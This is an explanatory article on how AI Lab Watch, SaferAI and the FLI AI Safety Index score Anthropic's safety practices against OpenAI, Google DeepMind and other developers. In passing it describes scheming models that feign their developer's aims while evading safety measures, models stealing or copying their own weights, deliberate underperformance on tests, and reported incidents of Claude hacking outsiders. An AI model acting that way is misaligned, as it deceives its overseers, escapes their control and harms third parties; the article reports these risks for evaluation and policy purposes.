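# How external safety ratings grade Anthropic against other frontier AI developers

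## The three ratings, and how AI Lab Watch scored Anthropic

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Its closest rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, the Google division behind the Gemini models. All three are frontier AI developers, meaning companies whose models are among the most capable. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek build similar models and usually appear in the same rankings.

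Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By March 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

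The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic lists nine versions of the RSP up to July 2026. Readers therefore need someone outside the company to check whether its policy is good and whether the company follows it. In October 2023, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues made an early attempt at an outside check that year, comparing the policies with the recommended practices in a rapid review, and found that the companies fell short. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had the more ambitious aim of giving companies an incentive to behave better by making their practices easier to compare. Governments have not made this work redundant. In July 2026, after the largest companies had weakened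 some of their commitments, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement for it.

Three outside raters have covered the leading companies in some depth. On the website AI Lab Watch (2025), a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of independent experts to give each company letter grades in six subject areas, most recently in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' written safety frameworks against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All three have put Anthropic at or near the top, but its marks look poor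 on each rater's own scale.

### How the scorecard worked

Stein-Perlman writes about AI strategy and governance, and he built the site because he worries that future AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe. He launched it in 2024 with no funding or organization behind it (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). He had originally wanted the project to get public attention, but by the launch he had concluded that he was not on track to achieve that. He released the site largely to learn from readers whether it was worth continuing.

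AI Lab Watch listed actions that a company should take, then looked for public evidence that the company takes them. A company therefore gets little credit for good work that it keeps private. In *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman argued that a company should announce and demonstrate its good safety practices, partly because announcing them makes the company more likely to follow through.

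Each action became a criterion with its own score, and related criteria formed a category. The weights for criteria and categories reflected how important Stein-Perlman thought each currently was for safety and how much the available evidence revealed about it. The overall score was the weighted average of the category scores. He described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

Anthropic initially scored 45 on the 2024 version. Stein-Perlman raised the score to 48 after Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent him corrections and clarified a couple of company policies. Stein-Perlman noted in *Questions for labs* that no other developer had sent substantive corrections at that point, so part of Anthropic's score came from having responded. OpenAI also did comparatively well that year. One reader at the launch interpreted the site as ranking OpenAI and Anthropic the "least-bad"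 of the companies.

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard's content from scratch. As of July 13, 2025, Anthropic scored 27% on the new version, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Anthropic's drop from 48 to 27% is not evidence that its behavior got worse, because the criteria changed. The new version, for example, had no category for internal governance, which the 2024 version graded.

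| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% (Meta) |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% (xAI) |
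| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 1% (Microsoft) |

After weighting, risk assessment supplies about 12 of Anthropic's 27 percentage points and safety research another 9.5, which is nearly four-fifths of the total. Scheming and extreme security together carry a third of the weight, but Anthropic got only one point from them. A company with the best mark any developer received in each category would have scored only 29%. Anthropic's low score therefore mostly reflects how far the whole industry was from meeting Stein-Perlman's list, and has very little to do with trailing its rivals.

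### Anthropic's marks by category

**Risk assessment.** Stein-Perlman wanted companies to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with severe harm, and uplift experiments, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. He also wanted them to prepare to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high. Anthropic scored highest, at 44%, 12 points ahead of OpenAI.

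The score was still under half, and an essay Stein-Perlman published the previous month helps explain why. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he complained that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not, so Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter tier of safeguards. It published thresholds for many of the tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion rested on, and Stein-Perlman thought two of the thresholds were absurd. For one set of hacking exercises, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had already passed two of the three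 exercises.

He also thought the companies were underestimating their models by failing to draw out their full abilities in testing. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable, but a gap of 0.30 is hard to dismiss when the two models' scores differ by only 0.03. Part of the reason for low scores is the number of attempts a model gets. Anthropic counted a single attempt on its AI research tasks, although it had once planned to allow ten. Google DeepMind also counted a single attempt at first on its one test of this kind. When it recalculated with several attempts, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

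This essay is in some tension with the scorecard. Stein-Perlman gave risk assessment the largest weight of any category, and it contributed most to Anthropic's lead. Yet he wrote that evaluations might not matter much, since he did not expect the results to change what companies do. The weights also accounted for how informative the evidence was, and companies publish a lot about their evaluations, which may explain the large weight.

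**Scheming risk prevention.** A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman thought current models showed signs that they would tend to scheme if they were more capable. He thought a company that cannot reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some of the schemers and to use possibly scheming models safely, especially inside the company. Anthropic got 3%, Google DeepMind led with 8%, and no company, including DeepSeek, got less than 2%.

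Stein-Perlman had raised the subject in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), when Anthropic issued version 2 of the RSP in October 2024. He found nothing in it about scheming, models stealing their own weights, or keeping an uncooperative model under control, apart from a parenthetical note on models that copy themselves. The first version had at least used the word "containment", which covers escape by the model as well as theft by people, while the second covered only security.

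Anthropic scored 68% for **boosting safety research**, the highest mark any company got in any category. It earned credit for researching extreme risks, publishing the research so that competitors could use it, and helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. The AI Safety Index has also drawn on Stein-Perlman's list of the companies' safety papers. In 2024 he urged Anthropic to publish more about its everyday safety work, such as its evaluations and attempts to break its own models, so that other developers could copy it.

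**Misuse prevention.** This category graded whether a company was ready to stop catastrophic misuse through its API, the channel by which outside programmers send requests to a model, once its models could enable such harm. Anthropic got 12%, against 5% for OpenAI and 4% for Google DeepMind. Until the summer, the companies had argued that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all since said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The argument for safety now depended on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that keeps extremists from stealing the model. Anthropic led this category, but 12% is a weak score for safeguards that had just become the main defense against misuse.

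**Preparation for extreme security.** For this category, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, to protect their code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) even from a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind got 5%, Anthropic got 3% and the other companies got 0%. According to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory page for Stein-Perlman's newsletter, he found that the companies' published plans for powerful AI aimed only at levels 3 to 4 on a five-level scale by the research institute RAND, and he called this very inadequate.

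The security standard that Anthropic's RSP then applied to its more dangerous models explicitly excluded state programs that target the company specifically. Stein-Perlman first criticized this standard as too vague to bind anybody, but changed his mind in the comments, persuaded that promising particular security measures would waste effort when nobody yet knows which measures will matter most. The two-point gap with Google DeepMind should not carry much weight. When a reader remarked in 2024 that Google's security was better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, Stein-Perlman said he had the same impression but could not find criteria that would capture it from public information.

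In the **sharing risk information** category, companies earned marks for telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities, though Stein-Perlman wanted them to hold back some capabilities research. Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 32%. xAI scored 28%, its only respectable mark, and Google DeepMind scored 13%.

The last category, planning, covered whether a company had a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero. Stein-Perlman thinks a responsible developer should openly discuss its situation, its views of the risks and what it would do in different circumstances, though he does not think it should stop work on its own. In a short review on a discussion forum, he wrote that no company had discussed these things openly, and he specifically said that *Core Views*, Anthropic's best-known statement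 of its outlook, did not count.

### Criticisms outside the 2025 categories

Some of Stein-Perlman's sharpest writing about Anthropic concerns its corporate governance, so it did not affect the 27%. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of its board and eventually a majority. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argues that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be. If Amazon and Google held much of the stock, he reasoned, it might be easy to reach, and the mere threat could keep the trustees in line. He objected to the secrecy rather than insisting that the Trust be all-powerful, and he could think of no good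 reason for the secrecy except that the details would look bad.

The Trust later elected a director, and by November 2024 it was due to choose three of the five directors, which resolved part of this concern. But Stein-Perlman's concern about the investors remains. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, Fortune (2026) pointed to the investors' supermajority power as the key difference from OpenAI's structure.

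Stein-Perlman also thought that the RSP left too much to Anthropic's own judgment, since under version 2 the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the important decisions. He wanted strong outside auditing, but Hatfield-Dodds replied that no outside organization could yet do it. A commenter from METR at least partly disagreed, writing that METR was short of staff but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

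Stein-Perlman had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its capability thresholds, after the fact, as only an early-warning line. An Anthropic researcher disputed this in the same discussion, and another reader checked the wording and largely agreed with the researcher. Stein-Perlman apologized and corrected the claim wherever he had made it.

### What a percentage meant

Announcing the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site then displayed so many scores. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would lose real information. Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, added that the scores helped readers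 find the interesting parts, such as a category where companies differed widely.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to score companies on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Other readers disagreed with the complaint, but nobody in the thread answered the question. Judging by the method, 100% would mean full credit for every action on Stein-Perlman's list, and 27% means about a quarter of the available credit, by his weights. The scale has no pass mark, so readers can't tell from it whether 50% would be tolerable or reckless, and a different grader with the same evidence could have moved Anthropic's total a long way by changing the weights. The order of the top three is less sensitive to the weights. Anthropic beat OpenAI in all seven categories, so no choice of category weights could have put OpenAI ahead. But Google DeepMind led Anthropic in scheming, security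 and planning, and a grader who cared mainly about those three would have ranked it first.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, the month of his newsletter's last issue. Anthropic was then working under version 2.2 of the RSP. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, so no AI Lab Watch score reflects it.

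## SaferAI's ratings of written risk management

SaferAI scores only what companies promise, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also consider what they do. Its researchers grade the commitments in a company's safety framework against the standards of older high-risk industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) applied this method to twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI. Google DeepMind got 20%, and the median was 18%.

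The wording of these documents now has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must send a framework to regulators. Vague promises are hard for regulators to enforce, which is one reason SaferAI gives them lower marks.

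### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

SaferAI divides risk management into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and testing, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. The four dimensions contain 65 criteria, which the researchers weighted by how important they judged each one to be.

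Each criterion gets a mark from 0 to 100%. Zero means that the framework does not mention the subject, 25% means a partial answer with few details, 50% a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% an exemplary approach. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". One researcher first marked three of the dimensions and another marked governance, then two more checked the marks for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published a reason for each of the 780 marks, with the relevant quotations, so a company can see which sentence lowered its score. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

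Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. They used these criteria anyway because regulators, investors and the public may come to expect similar assurance from AI companies. A score of 34% therefore measures how far Anthropic's policy is from what a mature high-risk industry would write, and gives very little indication of how likely an accident is.

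### Why Anthropic's rating fell after 2024

SaferAI first rated the companies in October 2024, on a five-point scale, and Anthropic came first. That same month, Anthropic replaced its original RSP with version 2. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible and nuanced, while keeping the central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought the policy had got worse. He argued that the old version had defined its capability thresholds and safeguards precisely, while the new one mostly described what Anthropic wanted to detect and what the safeguards should achieve, so outsiders could verify less and had to trust Anthropic with the details.

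SaferAI published new ratings in July 2025, this time as percentages. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), they covered the frameworks that companies had published that year. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than in 2024, and OpenAI moved past Google DeepMind into second place.

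SaferAI had also changed its method, which makes the fall hard to interpret. The 2024 ratings counted everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. The later paper counts only the framework, which lowers the score of a company that publishes a lot elsewhere. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers described open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers nobody has listed yet. Anthropic now gets 0% for finding unknown risks, because the paper gives credit only for commitments in the RSP. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that an old research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. That seems fair for a rating of commitments, but it means part of the fall doesn't reflect Anthropic's behavior.

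Papadatos's complaint, however, was about the text of the policy, and the later marks are consistent with it. The RSP sorts safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 describes the measures for ASL-2, the basic tier, in detail. For ASL-3, which covers more dangerous models, it mostly describes the results the measures should achieve, and Anthropic gets only 50% for precision on both security and misuse safeguards. So some of the fall probably reflects a real loss of precision, but SaferAI would have to score the first two versions of the RSP by a single method to show how much. The scores also don't show whether the loss made anyone less safe. Stein-Perlman, for one, came to accept a less specific security standard.

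Anthropic's further drop from 35 to 34% means very little. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists no new version between May 2025 and February 2026, so the lost point most likely came from SaferAI rechecking its marks. xAI's drop from 18 to 16% is easier to explain because xAI rewrote its framework in August 2025, changing "would" to "may" throughout and withdrawing a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

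### Where the 34% comes from

The table compares Anthropic with its main rivals and with G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates that ranked third. The last column gives the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
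| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Since the four dimensions count equally, Anthropic's total is a plain average: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25.

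In risk identification, Anthropic got 50% for covering the dangers that researchers already know about and 25% for explaining which ones it left out. It got zero for finding unknown risks, but this barely affects the ranking because no company got more than 10%. A company could promise to look for unknown risks, as an early version of OpenAI's framework did by setting up a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged. OpenAI still leads in risk identification, partly because it splits the risk of losing control of a model into specific dangers, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests.

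Risk analysis is Anthropic's weakest dimension. SaferAI wants each company to state its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a size of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company has done this, and Anthropic got 7% for the topic. SaferAI also wants thresholds in pairs, so that a model reaching a certain level of ability requires safeguards of a certain strength. The RSP has this structure, but version 2.2 did not specify what security or misuse protection ASL-4, the next tier up, would have to provide. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that waiting may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards will work. But Anthropic would then have to set the requirement when it already had, or nearly had, a model that needed it, when the commercial pressure to set it low would be greatest.

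Version 2.2 also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a small amount of risk, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework.

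The reasoning makes some sense for a single company, since holding back achieves less if the same dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies keep such a clause, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic scored 10% on showing that its safeguards would keep risk below a tolerable level, and OpenAI scored 25%. Google DeepMind scored 50% despite its own clause, because it gave reasons for the level of security it attached to each threshold.

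Anthropic does better on risk treatment. It earned the only 100% among the 780 marks, for committing to repeat its dangerous-capability evaluations both after a fixed time and after a set increase in computing power. It also got 75% for promising to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and 90% for sharing the results. These marks and Stein-Perlman's complaints can both be right, despite the tension between them, because SaferAI scored Anthropic's promises, while Stein-Perlman read its reports on the evaluations it actually ran. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method can't detect whether a company does what it promises, or whether the process it describes is any good. For example, a company could define its thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

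Protection against a model that escapes human control is the industry's weakest area within risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored 30% and Anthropic 14%. Anthropic had promised to develop "an affirmative case" that such a model would be safe, but gave no plan for doing so.

Governance contributes most to Anthropic's total. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or deploy models and oversees the policy. No other company scored above 25% on this measure. Anthropic also scored 90% for protecting staff who report problems, partly because it promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

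Some of the governance marks look generous. Stelling and colleagues point out that the officer approves decisions, so it is not clear that the officer can also check them independently. Anthropic got 75% for outside audits that examine whether it followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. It also got 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on changes to the policy and informs of its decisions before a deployment. Stein-Perlman's question about whether large stockholders could overrule the trustees does not affect that mark. OpenAI got 90% for a standing safety advisory group, compared with Anthropic's 10%, and 90% for a board committee on safety, backed by the board's power to reverse management's decisions, compared with Anthropic's 25%.

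### How much the lead over OpenAI means

OpenAI scored six points higher than Anthropic on risk identification and seven points higher on risk analysis. Anthropic scored three points higher on risk treatment and fourteen points higher on governance, so its first place depends on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would have ranked first.

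A single criterion, evaluation frequency, is enough to account for Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's full mark on it contributes 1.25 points to its total, while OpenAI got zero. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable graders could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The scores support the claim that Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies are clearly better than those of the other ten companies, but they are weak evidence of which of the two is better.

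### The peer ceiling

Anthropic's 34% is 20 percentage points below the peer ceiling of 54%. (The revised paper's conclusion still gives 51%, but its abstract and results give 54%, which matches the average of the four dimensions.) At least one other company has already promised each measure that makes up the gap. For example, Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security measures, and Meta explains how it would add a newly discovered danger to its risk assessments. But these measures are scattered across companies, and taking the best score on each whole dimension would give only 37.5%, so Anthropic could not close the gap by copying any one rival.

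Expecting one company to adopt all of these provisions may be unrealistic. Companies outside the top five AI developers score highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The remaining 46 percentage points are even harder to earn because no company has yet written the provisions they require.

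SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which the paper discloses in a footnote. G42 alone holds the top mark on three criteria, including 90% for a management risk committee, where the next best company got 25%. Without G42, the peer ceiling would fall by about 1.5 points, so the conflict of interest matters far more for G42's third place than for the paper's findings about Anthropic.

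### A score for version 2.2

The paper scored version 2.2 of the RSP. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues kept to the RSP because it was more comprehensive. Version 3.0, released in February 2026 after they had finished their assessment, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, though Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it did not lower any existing safeguards. The pause promise accounted for about 1.6 of Anthropic's 34 points. Losing those points alone would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, but the rest of the policy also changed, so the new version's score could be higher or lower.

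The Future of Life Institute's panel has since graded safety frameworks under the same four headings, using evidence up to June 2026, when version 3 was in force. It gave Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+.

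## What the ratings can show, and how defenders and critics use them

Anthropic came first in each of the ratings below, but they measure different things and its lead varies a lot.

| Rating | What it scores | Who scores | Latest evidence | Anthropic's rank | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Public evidence of action against extreme risks | One researcher | July 2025 | First of 7 (27%) | 6 points, over Google DeepMind |
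| SaferAI | Promises in written safety frameworks | SaferAI's own researchers | 2025, with version 2.2 of the RSP | First of 12 (34%) | 1 point, over OpenAI |
| AI Safety Index | Policies, conduct, research and test results | Seven outside experts | June 2026 | First of 9 (C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3) | 0.38 grade points, over OpenAI |

SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the 34% comes from its 2025 paper.

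As a share of each scale, Anthropic's lead is 6% on AI Lab Watch, 1% with SaferAI and about 9% on the Index. The Index turns letter grades into numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, and averages them across six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how well a company is preparing for extreme risks from future, more capable AI), governance and information sharing. The institute then rounds the average down to a letter, which left Anthropic 0.04 points short of a B- and OpenAI 0.02 short of a C+. (The institute's report prints OpenAI's grade as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. Rounding down gives a C, which is also what Axios reported.)

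### Why Anthropic stays first while its rivals move around

The raters all put Anthropic first, but for different reasons. On AI Lab Watch, about four points of its six-point lead came from risk assessment. By June 2026, the Index's panel rated OpenAI slightly higher in that domain because OpenAI tested for a broader range of risks and worked with a more diverse set of outside testers. Going by the letter grades, Anthropic's lead on the Index comes mainly from governance (a B against OpenAI's C), current harms (B- against C) and information sharing (B+ against B-). Governance also determines SaferAI's ranking, but Stein-Perlman did not score it in 2025. Anthropic keeps coming first because it does comparatively well in most of the areas the raters assess, while each rival has a larger weakness in at least one.

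A company's rating can depend heavily on the method used. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 22%. Google DeepMind's safety research raised its AI Lab Watch score but counted for little in SaferAI's rating. SaferAI's later paper gave Google DeepMind only 12% for governance, and the Index's panel found a similar weakness, complaining of "a lack of clear decision-making authority".

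Meta has the opposite profile. Its best domain on the Index is safety frameworks, where it got a C- and some praise for working out how its models could lead to harm. It got an F for existential safety and a D- for current harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta does best with the rater that reads only its policy, because the policy is better than the rest of its record.

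### Shared evidence

The three first places are weaker evidence because the raters did not work entirely separately. The Future of Life Institute based the safety frameworks domain of its Index on SaferAI's criteria, and SaferAI supplied the evidence behind SaferAI's own scores, although the Index's reviewers set their own grades. For existential safety, the institute started with Stein-Perlman's list of the companies' safety research, then added newer papers and companies he had not covered.

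Anthropic's top ranking doesn't depend on this overlap. The six domains count equally, and Anthropic would still come first if the institute dropped the two on safety frameworks and existential safety.

A bigger problem is that all three raters depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how much a company invests in protecting its model weights. If Anthropic's documents make its practices look better than they are, all three scores will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

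### The case for Anthropic

Even so, the ratings give Anthropic's defenders a good argument. The raters judged different things, so a quirk in one method, such as SaferAI's generous marks for Anthropic's governance, can't explain the other two results. Anthropic also kept first place on the Index after version 3 of the RSP dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more ambitious claim, that a careful company at the frontier makes its competitors more careful too. He set it out in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, after a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. They included:

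- $500 billion in deals for computing power, and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research.
- Version 3 of the RSP, and a separate compliance framework that binds Anthropic to nothing on the use of models inside the company.
- A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders.
- The draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

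Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. In response to Calvin's list, he pointed to decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. It had backed California's SB-53 when regulation was unpopular, blocked biological questions aggressively, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Pentagon and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic, though he thinks it had to make several of them for other reasons.

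Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the bar for everyone by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He says this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. The raters have a similar theory of their own influence. The Future of Life Institute hopes that the Index will improve companies' incentives, and Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company commits to a measure, its rivals will find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical.

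The best evidence for this is that most of Anthropic's rivals wrote frameworks after it published the RSP. But they agreed to do so at a government summit, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Its more demanding practices have spread less. The median score among SaferAI's twelve companies for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

The Index is a rough test of whether the industry is improving. The institute graded eight companies in both winter 2025 and summer 2026. Meta's grade rose, three companies' grades stayed the same, and the grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai fell. Between the two rounds the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, the single items of evidence that reviewers see within a domain, so those changes may explain some of the decline. But if the companies were in a race to the top, more than one of the eight grades should have risen.

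An influential company can also make it easier for others to lower their standards. One reviewer for the Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its framework had undermined frameworks "across the board". That probably blames Anthropic's February 2026 decision too much, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses tying their safeguards to what competitors do. The ratings are much stronger evidence that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals than that it leads them to raise their standards.

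### The case against treating first place as safety

Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If that mostly takes competent people who care about it, Anthropic looks good, with some operations to fix. If it takes much more, things look grim whichever company is ahead. A ranking of companies can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how hard the problem is.

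In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether being safer than the competition justifies building the technology at all, though he doesn't claim to know. He argues that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to race.

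The harshest criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

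The statement cites no ratings, and neither do Calvin's nine points or the list of costly decisions that Mowshowitz draws from Amodei's reply. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in September, the company cited its own testing and the RSP, and claimed to have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. AI Lab Watch's marks for misuse prevention, though low, would have supported that comparison.

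The Index's reviewers, by contrast, were commenting on evidence they had just graded. One of them warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The warning was about companies in general, but the grades are consistent with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward AI that improves itself, which was the main charge in the statement five months later.

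The critics' central complaint is already in the Index, but it is hard to see in the overall grade. Existential safety is one of six domains, and Anthropic's D+ there is averaged with a B+ for information sharing. On these grades, a reader who cares mainly about losing control of advanced AI has little reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Still, the statement isn't a finding of the Index, since the institute doesn't define a grade at which a company counts as safe. Anthropic's first place doesn't refute the statement either, because the signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single Anthropic out for presenting itself as the safe one.

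The critics' case is weaker on lobbying. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Index's panel thought Anthropic's engagement with policy was generally positive and criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind for hostility to regulation. Amodei says Anthropic wanted a stronger SB-53 than the one that passed. The draft bill, which leaked after the panel had graded Anthropic, is better evidence for the critics. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

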